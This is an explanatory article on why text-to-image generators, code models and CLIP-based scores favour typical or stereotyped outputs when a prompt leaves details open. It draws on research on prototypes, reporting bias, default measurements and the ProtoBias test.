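# Short text descriptions as targets: why generators fall back on typical and stereotyped outputs

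## What a short description leaves open

A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Related programs produce 3D objects, computer code or more text. Many different pictures can fit a prompt of only a word or two, but a generator given the same short prompt repeatedly often returns nearly the same picture. When the prompt names a kind of person, that picture often shows a social stereotype.

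The prompt "a cookie" does not specify the cookie's shape, size, colour or filling, or whether someone has bitten into it. It also leaves open the plate, the table, the light, and whether the picture is a photograph or a drawing. Any picture has to include a specific choice for nearly all of these details. A prompt like this is an underdetermined description, which means that it leaves details open, so many clearly different outputs satisfy it. Many papers use the term "underspecified prompt".

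Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, argue that any description of reasonable length must omit much of what a picture shows. People leave out some details because they are too ordinary to mention, such as where the light comes from. Other details depend on place. "A woman eating breakfast beside her pet" suggests different foods and animals in different countries, and a picture of a man counting money in a car has to show a particular country's banknotes and a steering wheel on the left or right. A picture may also need an object that the text doesn't mention, such as the knife or other tool in "a monkey cutting a cake". The paper takes a position and reports no measurements, but readers can check its examples by trying to draw them.

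Ambiguity is a separate problem from missing detail, although Hutchinson and colleagues use "underspecification" for both. In "The man picked up the bat", the bat could be an animal or sports equipment. Even after a reader settles on sports equipment, the sentence leaves open the bat's length, colour and wear.

### A set without probabilities

A description divides pictures into those that fit and those that do not. A round cookie and a star-shaped one fit the words "a cookie" equally well, and the words do not determine how many of a hundred pictures should show stars. So "a fair sample of what the text allows" has no definite meaning until someone assigns weights to the shapes. The weights could be each shape's share of the cookies that bakers sell or of those that people photograph, or they could be equal for every shape on some list. These three options will usually differ, and the prompt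 gives no basis for choosing between them.

It can even be unclear which things a description covers. In the experiment reported in *Natural categories*, Princeton undergraduates agreed about clear cases, such as whether a chair is furniture, but disagreed about bookends and often changed their own answers between sessions.

Hutchinson and colleagues propose two responses to an open description. Under "Ambiguity In, Ambiguity Out", a picture should leave open whatever the text leaves open: "a boss" could be a stick figure or a person facing away from the viewer, and a cookie could be shown edge-on to hide its shape. Under "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", the system returns several pictures that cover the possible interpretations, so "a boss" yields many different people. They expect the second approach to be more workable, but acknowledge the difficulty that somebody has to decide what range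 of possibilities the pictures should represent.

### Prototypes

In the 1970s the psychologist Eleanor Rosch showed that people treat some members of a category as better examples than others. A prototype is the member that people, or models, treat as the most typical.

In *Cognitive Representations of Semantic Categories*, Rosch (1975) gave 209 students lists of 50 to 60 members for each of ten categories, including fruit, bird, furniture and weapon. The students rated each item from 1, a very good example of the category, to 7, a very poor example or not a member at all. Rosch illustrated the task with colours, explaining that an orangish red is still red but not as good an example as a "true" red. She also told the students not to confuse typicality with liking, since someone might prefer to own a Pekinese but still consider a German shepherd a better example of a dog. When she split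 the students randomly into two halves, the halves' average ratings correlated at 0.97 or higher in every category (1 would be perfect agreement).

Averages over a hundred people hide disagreement between individuals, though. *Typicality* (Dieciuc and Folstein, 2018), a review of the later research, describes an experiment in which individuals' judgments correlated with each other at only 0.45. The correlation rose to 0.70 when the experimenters specified a situation. The situation also changes the ranking. People who pictured a midmorning break ranked tea above milk as a typical drink, while people who pictured a donut shop at a truck stop ranked milk higher.

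People tend to see a member of a category as more typical the more attributes it shares with other members. Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, had 400 students list the attributes of 120 items, twenty from each of six categories. They then scored each item by how many other members of its category shared its attributes. The scores correlated closely with typicality rankings (0.84 to 0.94). The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, and the five least typical had two. Rosch and Mervis found the same pattern in photographs and other pictures of single kinds of object, such as fifteen different chairs, though it was somewhat weaker for lamps (0.69). So even when every picture plainly shows a chair, people agree that some are better examples than others.

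A category member can resemble the rest without being common. In the typicality order that Rosch and Mervis used for weapons, the gun comes first, the cannon seventh and fists fourteenth, though fists must be used in far more fights than cannons. Experts' ratings depart further from frequency. Dieciuc and Folstein report that Menominee fishing experts in Wisconsin rated sturgeon and trout as the most typical fish, while European American experts chose gamefish, and that each group followed what it valued. Frequency still matters, since undergraduates who rated trees went almost entirely by how familiar each tree was to them. But frequency counts and typicality ratings cannot replace each other.

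Typicality is also different from correctness. A penguin is a less typical bird than a robin but is just as much a bird. *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics* (Roy, Bhatia and Eger, 2026) gives the example of a prompt for an animal near a pond with exactly one small branch in the background. A picture of a cockroach with one branch behind it satisfies the prompt, while a picture of a cat that breaks the condition about the branch does not, even though most people consider a cat a more typical animal.

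### Stereotypes

A stereotype is a socially learned association between a group of people and a trait, role or look, which people apply as if it held for the group. Some scholars classify stereotypes as a type of prototype. Lakoff (1998), in *Exemplars and prototypes*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, names typical cases, ideal cases and social stereotypes as different types of prototype, and criticizes psychologists for conflating them although people draw different inferences from each. Distinguishing stereotypes from typical cases is useful because a stereotyped trait need not be common in the group.

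Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2016), in *Stereotypes*, put this into a formula. In their model a trait comes to mind for a group when the following ratio is high:

Pr(trait | group) / Pr(trait | comparison group)

The numerator is the share of the group that has the trait, and the denominator is the share in the group people are comparing it with. Bordalo and colleagues' main example is "Florida residents are elderly." Only about 17% of Florida's residents are elderly, and the largest age bracket is 19 to 44, but Florida differs most from the rest of the United States in its share of over-65s. Red hair is similarly associated with the Irish, though only about 10% of them have it. This is one of several theories, and Bordalo and colleagues contrast it with a sociological approach, in which stereotypes are false and derogatory generalisations that reflect prejudice, and an economic one,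 in which they are a rational use of group averages.

A drift toward the most common output cannot explain every stereotype. In a hundred pictures generated for the prompt "an Irish person", about ten would show red hair if hair colour followed the real shares, and none would if every picture showed the most common colour. A batch full of redheads must have another cause, either training pictures that already overrepresent red hair or a process that rewards what is distinctive about the group.

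The word "typical" needs extra care when applied to people. Roy and colleagues, who also study pictures of people, describe associations between groups and attributes that people learn socially and datasets overrepresent. They do not claim that any identity is more typical than another.

### What an image generator learns

Many image generators are diffusion models. To train one, developers add random noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They repeat this with a very large number of pictures and different amounts of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes it step by step until an image remains. At each step, it uses the network's estimate of the noise, which is based on the current picture and the prompt. Flow models work similarly.

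Different starting noise generally leads to a different picture, so a prompt determines only how probable each output is. Statisticians call this a conditional distribution and write it p(x|t), the probability of output x given text t. The weights that the prompt lacked come from the training pictures and their captions. Hutchinson and colleagues expect a model to fall back on correlations in that data wherever a prompt leaves a detail open. The resulting weights may differ a good deal from the shares in any bakery.

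The practical way to find what share of a generator's cookies are round is to generate many pictures and count, since the share can't be read directly off the network. *GRADE* (Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues, 2024) does this with prompts that name an object and leave its attributes open, from "a cookie during Christmas festivities" to "a cookie in a volcano crater". A second model, which answers questions about images, then identifies the shape in each picture. In one such count, 98% of the cookies were round.

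### Four requests in the same words

In a hypothetical example, a generator has learned three shapes for the prompt "a cookie": round with 70% probability, star with 20% and square with 10%. For simplicity, each shape corresponds to exactly one picture.

A measure of variety is useful here. Rassin and colleagues use normalised entropy, which runs from 0, where every output has the same value, to 1, where all values are equally frequent. For n possible values with shares p₁ to pₙ, the formula is:

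normalised entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + pₙ log₂ pₙ) / log₂ n

For the learned shares, the numerator is about 1.157 and the denominator, log₂ 3, is about 1.585, so the normalised entropy is 0.73.

A developer can use these shares in at least four ways. Sampling draws pictures at the learned rates. Sharpening makes likely shapes even more likely by raising each share to a power above 1 and rescaling the results to add up to 100%. For example, cubing 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 gives 0.343, 0.008 and 0.001, and dividing these by their total of 0.352 raises the round cookie's share from 70% to 97.4%. Maximising always returns the most likely picture. Covering gives every shape the same share, regardless of what the model learned.

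| Procedure | Power | Round | Star | Square | Normalised entropy | Chance that four pictures are not all round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.73 | 76% |
| Sharpening | 3 | 97.4% | 2.3% | 0.3% | 0.12 | 10% |
| Maximising | no upper limit | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0% |
| Covering | 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1 | 99% |

The four procedures all raise the shares to a power and rescale them, differing only in the power used, as the second column shows. A power of 1 changes nothing, a power of 0 makes all the shares equal, and as the power grows without limit, the share of the most likely shape approaches 100%. Round cookies start out 3.5 times as likely as stars, and cubing the shares makes them about 43 times as likely. Language models have a comparable setting, the temperature, which applies to one word or word fragment at a time. A temperature of one third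 cubes the probabilities and rescales them.

All four rows fit the prompt, since every picture shows a cookie. An evaluator who checked the pictures one at a time would find no fault in any row, even the one with no stars or squares. The rows differ only as sets, and people who type the same two words may want different ones. Someone who needs an icon that everyone recognises at once may be happy with the most likely picture. A researcher who wants to know what the training data looked like needs the learned rates, while a baker looking for ideas would rather see one of each shape.

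Maximising and covering also depend on how pictures are grouped, which the table does not show. With real pictures, the most likely picture may not have the most likely shape. If the 70% for round cookies were spread evenly over a thousand different pictures, each would have a probability of 0.07%, and a single square cookie with the whole 10% would be more likely than any of them. Covering gives each shape on the list an equal share, so splitting "star" into five-pointed and six-pointed stars raises the stars from a third of the pictures to half. Normalised entropy also depends on the list. If the list had ten shapes, seven of which never appear, the learned shares would score 0.35 instead of 0.73, even though the pictures were the same.

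## Everyday objects and small programs: what models choose when a detail is left out

Rassin and colleagues generated 720,000 images with 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, from Stable Diffusion 1.1 to FLUX.1-dev, to find out which details the models fill in when the prompt omits them. The count in which 98% of cookies were round was part of this study.

### Counting the defaults

Rassin and colleagues chose 100 common concepts, such as a suitcase, a teapot and a bear. For each one, the language model GPT-4o wrote three prompts with a familiar setting and three with an unlikely setting. Each image model generated 100 pictures per prompt. GPT-4o also wrote about four questions per concept, such as "What shape is the teapot?", with a list of possible answers, and chose an answer for each picture. The researchers discarded pictures that fitted no answer on the list, usually because the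 object was missing, and calculated the normalised entropy of the answers for the rest. To check GPT-4o's answers, three people answered the question for each of 1,000 pictures, and GPT-4o's answer matched the majority's 90.2% of the time.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 0.64 on average and FLUX.1-dev scored 0.47 when the six prompts for each concept were pooled. For single prompts, the averages were 0.53 and 0.32. Scores for individual attributes tend to fall near one end of the scale or the other. For example, FLUX.1-dev spread neon signs at a retro diner almost evenly over the listed locations (0.99), but every rug it drew for a palace had a pattern (0).

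A default is a detail that a model adds to most outputs even though the prompt did not ask for it. Rassin and colleagues set the threshold at 80% of pictures. By this standard, between 39% and 56% of the 405 combinations of concept and attribute had a default, depending on the model. Every tie from Stable Diffusion 3 was a necktie rather than a bow tie, and every clock from FLUX.1-schnell was analogue.

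A model can score low without being at fault. Stable Diffusion 1.1 drew bricks in a stack 97.4% of the time, but most photographs of bricks probably also show several together. Normalised entropy is highest when every answer has an equal share, so a model that matched the real shares exactly could still score badly. Long answer lists also lower the scores, as with the cookie shapes. The list for a bin's material has 16 entries and counts metal, steel, stainless steel and aluminium separately. All 12 models were scored with the same lists, though, so comparisons between models are more reliable than the scores themselves.

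The models also make similar choices. Even for the two that differed most, Stable Diffusion 1.1 and FLUX.1-dev, changing the answers for an average of 22% of one model's pictures would make its shares match the other's. Models also share defaults about people. *IMPLICIT-Bench* (2026) found that four generators all drew a politician as a man.

### What captions leave out

Reporting bias is people's tendency not to mention what they consider obvious. Someone captioning a photograph of a yellow banana will probably write "banana", but might write "green banana" for an unripe one. As a result, pictures captioned "banana" are more uniform than pictures of bananas in general.

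Suppose a collection has 800 pictures of yellow bananas and 200 of green ones, and the captions mention colour for 5% of the yellow bananas and 60% of the green ones. That leaves 760 yellow and 80 green bananas whose captions don't mention colour. Yellow bananas make up 80% of the whole collection but about 90% of this group, and a generator learns what "banana" means when no colour is given mainly from this group.

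*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) used research on how people communicate to predict which kinds of information captions would omit, and confirmed that public collections of captioned images contain little of it. Models trained on these collections did poorly at reasoning about images that depends on this information. Caption writers included some of the missing information when given more specific instructions.

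Rassin and colleagues tested whether generators reproduce the narrow range of pictures that comes with vague captions. They used LAION, a public collection of captioned web images that supplied the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.1, 1.4 and 2.1. For each model, they chose 50 combinations of concept and attribute, and collected up to 150 captions per concept that mention the concept without stating or implying the attribute. They excluded "a classic chocolate chip cookie", for example, because it implies a round shape. They then generated 20 pictures from each caption and compared them with the original pictures.

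The original pictures had a normalised entropy of 0.64 to 0.65, and the generated ones 0.62 to 0.68. Both sets favoured the same answers, with correlations of 0.73 to 0.88. When Rassin and colleagues used newly written prompts instead of LAION captions, the correlations fell to 0.61 to 0.72, but the entropy stayed similar, at 0.58 to 0.68.

These three models therefore got much of their narrowness from the training data. However, they are among the most varied of the 12. FLUX.1-dev scores much lower, and this test doesn't show whether its training pictures were more uniform or something else in its development narrowed its output.

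A generator can reproduce how often a few attributes appear and still lose other kinds of variety. It could draw the right share of round cookies, for example, but vary the plates and lighting less than photographers do. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) scored how much real and generated images varied when they had the same label or caption. With 20,000 images from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, the real images scored 54.15 and those from the best generator scored 49.95. Real images also scored highest with captions, and the gap grew with the number of images.

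### What a model can draw on request

A model that draws only wooden tables may be unable to draw glass ones, or it may draw them only when the prompt mentions glass. In *DIMCIM*, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025) measured default behaviour and ability separately. They took captions for 30 kinds of everyday object, excluding people, and had a language model remove the visual details, so that "A wooden table in a living room" became "A table in a living room". The model then added one detail at a time, such as "metal". This produced 930 vague prompts and 14,641 specific ones.

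To score the pictures, a second model estimates the probability that each one shows a metal table, a wooden table and so on. The score for an attribute *a* is:

S(a) = average probability of a − average probability of the alternatives

Suppose the estimates for a batch of tables average 0.9 for wood, 0.1 for glass and 0.1 for metal. The scores are then 0.8 for wood and −0.4 each for glass and metal. Default diversity, which Teotia and colleagues call the Does-It Metric, is 1 minus the average of these scores, ignoring the minus signs. Here it is 1 − 0.53 = 0.47, while perfect balance would give 1. Success on request, the Can-It Metric, is the average score of an attribute when the prompt names it.

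With vague prompts, all four models that Teotia and colleagues tested mostly drew passenger planes, wooden tables and perched birds. When the prompts asked for military planes, glass tables or flying birds, at least some of the models could draw them. But specifying a detail doesn't always work. All four models had trouble drawing beds without pillows. One model, LDM3.5L, struggled to draw birds with closed wings when asked, even though it often drew them for vague prompts.

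Teotia and colleagues also varied guidance, a setting that pushes the output further toward the prompt. In Flow-Int, a proprietary model, stronger guidance improved success on request but reduced default diversity:

| Model | Parameters | Guidance | Default diversity | Success on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 2.0 | 0.839 | 0.261 |
| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 5.0 | 0.809 | 0.309 |
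| Flow-Int | 1.9 billion | 7.5 | 0.802 | 0.315 |
| LDM2.1 | 1.5 billion | 7.5 | 0.815 | 0.299 |
| LDM3.5L | 8.1 billion | 7.5 | 0.799 | 0.374 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 12 billion | 7.5 | 0.785 | 0.326 |

To trace the defaults to their source, they used a version of Flow-Int trained only on CC12M, a public collection of captioned web images. They found the CC12M images that show each object and scored them the same way as the generated ones. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.85. For instance, ceramic bowls were common and wooden bowls were rare in both sets of images.

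Flying birds were an exception, because the model rarely drew them for vague prompts even though they were fairly common in the training images. Teotia and colleagues conclude that adding more pictures of a neglected attribute may not be enough to make a model draw it by default.

Reporting bias could explain this exception, although they did not test this. They counted every training image that showed a bird, whatever its caption said, whereas Rassin and colleagues counted only images with vague captions. If people tend to write "flying" when a bird is in the air and just "bird" when it is on a branch, the model would learn to associate "bird" alone with perched birds. More pictures of flying birds would then help only if some of their captions didn't mention flight. The prompts may also have contributed, because they kept the settings of the original captions and some of those settings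 suit a perched bird better.

### Are larger models narrower?

The evidence that size itself makes a model's outputs less varied is weak. Rassin and colleagues found a correlation of −0.70 between model size and output variety, and the largest model in the table above has the lowest default diversity. But they warn against drawing causal conclusions from 12 models with different training data and designs. Eleven of the 12 fall into four groups, each with a shared backbone, so they are not independent cases.

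Closer comparisons show little effect of model size. Stable Diffusion 3, with 2 billion parameters, scores 0.47, the same as FLUX.1-dev with 12 billion. The three DeepFloyd models score 0.64, 0.62 and 0.61, from smallest to largest. SDXL-Turbo, a version of SDXL that needs fewer steps to make a picture, scores 0.52 against SDXL's 0.59, though they share a backbone. Settings can matter as much as the choice of model. Raising Flow-Int's guidance from 2.0 to 7.5 reduced its default diversity by 0.037, more than the 0.030 difference between the smallest and largest models in the table.

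Another possible explanation is that newer and larger models follow prompts more closely. In Rassin and colleagues' data, models whose pictures more often fitted none of the listed answers, usually because the object was missing, also had more variety (correlation 0.80). Training a model to follow prompts might reduce its variety, whatever its size. But following prompts well does not always go with low variety, since LDM3.5L has both higher default diversity and more success on request than FLUX.1-dev.

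Human judges have even found newer models more varied. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) had people compare sets of eight pictures from five models and answer questions such as which set had more variety in the colour of the apples. People judged Imagen 3 and Flux 1.1 the most varied, ahead of older models such as Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2.

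How accurately people judge variety depends heavily on the question they are asked. In a trial using eight-picture sets of known variety, people gave the right answer for 27% of the sets when the question did not name an attribute. Naming the attribute raised this to 53%, and asking people to count the different versions first raised it to 78%. However, counting versions ignores how evenly they are spread. A set of seven red apples and one green one has two colours, as does a set with four of each, but its normalised entropy over those colours is 0.54 rather than 1.

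Measurements that include models from 2025 show a decline in usable variety. In *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026) had thirteen open models released between 2022 and 2025 each generate 500 pictures for each of 200 ImageNet categories, with the category's name as the prompt. They trained image classifiers entirely on generated pictures and then tested them on real photographs. If a generator produces only one kind of teapot, a classifier trained on its pictures will miss many real teapots.

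A classifier trained on pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) recognised 45.5% of real photographs, compared with 73.0% for one trained on real photographs. The figure fell to 19.3% with pictures from FLUX.1-dev (2024) and 9.9% with pictures from Qwen-Image (August 2025). The classifier trained on Qwen-Image pictures still recognised 97.9% of new pictures from that model, so it had learned the categories, but only as they appear in Qwen-Image's pictures. Prompts with detailed descriptions of real photographs improved the results and brought the generated pictures closer to the range found in real photographs.

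These accuracies reflect more than variety, because newer models also draw fine textures less realistically, and classifiers rely on texture. The decline also wasn't steady. Stable Diffusion 3 came second with 39.4%, although it scored near the bottom in Rassin and colleagues' count. Different settings may explain some of this discrepancy, since Adamkiewicz and colleagues used a low guidance of 2.0, while Rassin and colleagues kept each model's defaults.

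### Unfamiliar words

All of these experiments used prompts with words the models could recognise. When a model can't recognise the words, different prompts can produce the same picture. In *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*, Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) gave the commercial generator Midjourney 130 prompts that it was unlikely to recognise, including invented names, misspelled words, web addresses, and words in Finnish and Tagalog. Ten images kept recurring with small variations, among them a woman with a bird in place of a hat. Some of the prompts had a clear meaning, such as "hevonen", the Finnish word for "horse".

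All the prompts used the same seed, a number that determines the starting noise. If the model can make little use of the text, the noise should largely determine the picture, so prompts with the same seed should produce near copies. When Simonen and colleagues changed the seed, they got different images that shared only some of the motifs.

They then looked for the same pattern in ordinary use, where seeds are usually random. They collected 757,728 images that Midjourney had made from 189,432 short user prompts, and searched for groups of similar images with unrelated prompts. They found 4,715 such groups, containing just under 5% of the images. The share for all Midjourney images could be quite different, since the collection excluded prompts longer than 25 characters. Longer prompts usually contain some words that the model has learned, and those words determine the picture.

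Users may not notice that the model has ignored a word. In a survey of 48 people, a default image got an average satisfaction rating of 2.4 out of 7, compared with 4.6 for a picture that matched its prompt. But another picture, meant to show a woman with a raven on her head, got 4.9 even though Simonen and colleagues had secretly replaced "raven" with a nonsense word before generating it.

### Vague programming tasks

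People can see the details that an image model has chosen, but the choices in a program can stay hidden until someone runs it on an unusual input. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, give the example of a request for the maximum value in a list that mixes integers, decimal numbers and text. The language models they tested consistently wrote programs that return the largest number of any kind, but the task's tests required the largest integer. Both readings give 9 for a list with 2, 9 and a word, and they differ only when the largest number is a decimal.

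Richter and Papadakis tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B on three sets of Python tasks, including versions that other researchers had deliberately made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They requested up to ten programs per task and counted programs as equivalent if they gave the same output for every test input. On the vague versions of MBPP, a set of 378 short tasks, all ten programs were equivalent for 50% to 73% of the tasks, depending on the model and the type of vagueness. When they requested 25 programs, all 25 were equivalent for 24% to 62% of the tasks.

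Vague descriptions led to more varied programs on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, disagreement between programs was 2.8 times as high as with the original descriptions. But on many tasks, every program followed the same reading. On 23% to 55% of the vague MBPP tasks, that shared reading failed the original tests, compared with 10% to 11% for the original descriptions. Some of these programs may be reasonable answers to the vague request, since the tests accept only what the original author intended. The tasks are also small and their vagueness is artificial, so the rates in real projects could differ. Richter and Papadakis did not examine training data, so it is unclear whether the models copied these preferences from it, as the image generators seem to have done.

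Some programming tools generate several programs and ask the user a question only if the programs behave differently. Richter and Papadakis simulated such a tool with GPT-4.1-mini, using a language model in place of the user. On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the questions raised the share of correct programs from 36.4% to 51.3%, below the 75.8% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. For 23% of the tasks, the tool returned a wrong program without asking anything, because all the programs behaved the same way.

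Generating more programs helps, but the cost grows quickly. If a different reading has probability ε of appearing in each program, the chance that it appears in none of k programs is (1 − ε)ᵏ. A reading with a 10% probability will be absent from all of ten programs about 35% of the time. To be 95% confident of catching any reading with a probability of at least 1%, a tool would need about 300 programs per task. Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would cost more than $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with about $13 for ten programs per task.

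## How text–image scores rank typical and untypical examples

Developers usually have too many generated pictures to check by eye whether each one follows its prompt, so they use a text–image score, a trained model's rating of how well a picture fits a text. They use these scores to compare generators, filter collections of pictures and sometimes train generators further. For the prompt "a bird", a score that measured only correctness would rate pictures of robins and penguins equally. But the best-known score comes from a model that learned to match pictures with their captions, and people rarely caption a picture of a penguin "bird".

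### How CLIP learns from captions

That model is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It learned from 400 million captioned pictures from the web, as *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) explains. CLIP has two neural networks. One turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. The similarity between the picture and the text is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

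Each training step uses a batch of 32,768 pictures and their captions. The training program calculates the cosine for every combination of picture and caption in the batch. For each caption tᵢ, it then converts the cosines into probabilities that each picture is the one that came with it. The true picture xᵢ gets the probability:

exp(cos(xᵢ, tᵢ) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(xₖ, tᵢ) / τ)

The sum runs over all the pictures in the batch. The temperature τ controls how much a small difference in cosine affects the probabilities, and *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) gives its final value in training as 0.01. The program also looks for the right caption for each picture, and adjusts both networks to make the true pairs more probable. This is called contrastive training, because a picture's cosine with a caption matters only relative to the other cosines in the batch.

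Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, turned the cosine into a score for image captions:

CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cosine, 0)

The cosines Hessel and colleagues observed ranged from about 0 to 0.4, so CLIPScore multiplies them by 2.5 to spread the scores over roughly 0 to 1. On 17,000 expert ratings of captions, CLIPScore had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the experts, compared with 0.45 for SPICE, an older measure that needs human-written captions for comparison. When they paired a true caption with a copy that had one wrong noun phrase, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle", the true caption scored higher 87% of the time.

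These tests all compared different captions for the same picture, whereas people who evaluate image generators compare different pictures for the same text. A score can work well for one comparison and badly for the other.

### From matching captions to ranking pictures

Suppose someone sees a caption and a batch of pictures, one of which came with it. A picture is a strong candidate if pictures like it often have this caption. It is a weaker candidate if such pictures are common under all captions, because then it could easily be in the batch by chance. By Bayes' rule, the best estimate of each picture's probability is proportional to:

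p(x|t) / p(x)

Both probabilities refer to the training pictures, and p(x) is the probability of picture x regardless of its caption. CLIP's probabilities match this estimate if the cosine divided by τ equals a constant plus the logarithm of the ratio.

The same result holds when CLIP is trained in both directions at once. Uesaka, Suzuki and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Point Set Embedding for Multimodal Contrastive Learning Toward Optimal Similarity Metric*, restate a proof that, with very large batches, the ideal score is:

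s(x, t) = log [p(x, t) / (p(x) p(t))] + constant

The logarithm is called the pointwise mutual information of the picture and the caption. Its average over all true pairs is the mutual information between pictures and captions, which measures how much knowing a picture reduces uncertainty about its caption. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes CLIP's training as a practical way to increase this quantity.

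Since p(x, t) equals p(t|x) times p(x), the ideal score can also be written as:

s(x, t) = log p(t|x) − log p(t) + constant

Subtracting log p(t) helps when choosing a caption for a picture because it favours specific captions. "Penguin" is a much rarer caption than "bird", so it gets a large bonus on a penguin picture. When pictures are compared for a fixed text, log p(t) is the same for all of them and doesn't affect their ranking. The best picture for the text "bird" is then the one with the highest p(t|x), the picture people are most likely to caption with exactly that word.

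### Robins and penguins

Psychologists call the name that people naturally use for an object its entry-level name. Vicente Ordonez and colleagues, who design systems to predict these names, give "bird" as the entry-level name for an American robin and "penguin" for a chinstrap penguin. They attribute the difference to the robin being a more typical bird. People also use a wider range of names for untypical objects, according to research reviewed in *The Impact of Familiarity on Naming Variation* (2023). If captions for an unusual bird use several different names, each name appears in a smaller share of them.

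Suppose a collection has 100 robin photos and 20 penguin photos, and people caption 50% of the robins "bird" but only 5% of the penguins. Then 50 robins and one penguin have that caption, so the ratio of robins to penguins rises from 5:1 in the whole collection to 50:1 among the photos captioned "bird". The same reporting bias made the bananas without a stated colour so uniformly yellow. A generator that reproduced these shares would still draw an occasional penguin, but a program that simply picks the image with the highest score will always choose a robin, because 50% is more than 5%.

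The choice stays the same even if penguins are far more common than robins:

| Robin photos | Penguin photos | Robins captioned "bird" | Penguins captioned "bird" | Robins when sampling from "bird" captions | Robins when maximising the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 50 | 1 | 98% | 100% |
| 20 | 100 | 10 | 5 | 67% | 100% |

The number of photos affects p(x|t), which a generator learns, but not p(t|x). *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) gives the chicken as an example of a common but not very typical bird. If people caption chickens "chicken", more photos of chickens will not raise their score for "bird".

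The difference in score is small. The natural logarithm of the ratio of 50% to 5% is about 2.3, and multiplying by the temperature of 0.01 gives a cosine difference of about 0.023, or 0.06 on CLIPScore's scale. Differences in lighting or background could easily outweigh this for a particular pair of photos. But when a program searches many pictures for the highest score, even a small advantage can decide which kind of bird it finds.

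### Caricatures and printed words

In 2021, before diffusion models became the usual way to make pictures from text, programmers used CLIP to search for pictures that matched a text. A generator turned a latent vector into a picture, and CLIP scored how similar the picture was to the text, as *Machine Learning for Brain Disorders* (2023) describes. The program then adjusted the latent vector to raise the score and repeated the process many times.

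The highest-scoring picture need not look like any common picture. A simple drawing of a bird of no particular species might score higher for "bird" than any photo of a robin, since some people would caption the photo "robin" but would have little reason to caption the drawing anything except "bird". Exaggerating the features that distinguish birds from other animals, as a caricature does, could also raise the score by making other captions less likely.

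The same process can produce stereotypes of people. The ratio p(x|t) / p(x) has the same form as the ratio Bordalo and colleagues use to explain which traits come to mind for a group. Suppose that 10% of pictures captioned "an Irish person" show red hair, compared with 2% of all pictures of people, and that 50% of both show brown hair. The ratio is 5 for red hair and 1 for brown hair, so maximising an ideal score would produce only redheads.

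Words printed in a picture can also raise its score. Many captions on the web repeat text from the picture, such as the title on a poster. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) calls these "parrot captions" and gives the example of a picture that contains the words "how to make bubbles that bounce" and has the same words as its caption. *Language-biased image classification* (2022) found that adding a word to a picture shifted CLIP's classification toward that word. A picture of a sign reading "BIRD" could therefore score well for "bird" without showing a bird.

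### Where CLIP departs from the ideal

The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible score and that the networks can represent it. Uesaka and colleagues show that the second assumption fails in practice. To reproduce the ideal score exactly, each vector would need roughly as many numbers as there are distinct things to represent, but vectors in the version of CLIP that Hessel and colleagues used have 512 numbers.

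The probabilities also refer to CLIP's training data, which has a different mix of subjects from the web. The developers collected image–text pairs using 500,000 search queries, with at most 20,000 pairs for each. This limits how much the most common subjects can dominate, and it may also change how often penguin pictures in the collection have the caption "bird". Most captions are longer than one word, so CLIP's score for "bird" depends partly on captions that contain the word among others. A caption such as "a penguin and other flightless birds" might bring penguin pictures closer to "bird" than the example suggests.

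An ideal score subtracts log p(t), so it should be lower for common texts than for rare ones, all else being equal. Castro, Ignat and Mihalcea (2023), in *Scalable Performance Analysis for Vision-Language Models*, found instead that CLIP's scores were higher when a caption contained more frequent words. This does not affect comparisons between pictures for the same text, but it suggests that CLIP's scores don't follow the formula closely.

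CLIP's text vectors show some of the expected pattern, in which a general phrase is closest to its most typical example. *Faces in Things, Faces in Nothing* (2026) compared general phrases about faces with more specific ones. In one version of CLIP, "a face" had a cosine of 0.946 with the text for a human face, 0.917 with an animal face and 0.875 with a cartoon face. In a larger version, the human face scored 0.046 above the next category. These comparisons involve only texts, so researchers have to test pictures separately to find out how the scores rank them.

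### Typical but wrong: the ProtoBias test

In January 2026, Roy and colleagues released ProtoBias, a set of 45,400 pairs of generated pictures for testing text–image scores. Each pair has a correct but untypical picture and a typical one that breaks one condition in the prompt. The cockroach and the cat near a pond are one pair. Another prompt describes a bird on a rock in a particular position relative to a tree stump. The correct picture shows a penguin in that position, and the wrong one shows a robin with the stump on the other side.

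To make the pairs, Roy and colleagues had language models write three versions of each scene. The first uses a general word such as "bird", the second replaces it with "penguin", and the third replaces it with "robin" and changes one detail, usually a number, a colour or the position of a secondary object. Three image generators drew the second and third versions, and two other models discarded any picture that did not match its own description. Roy and colleagues then used the scores being tested to rate both pictures against the first version.

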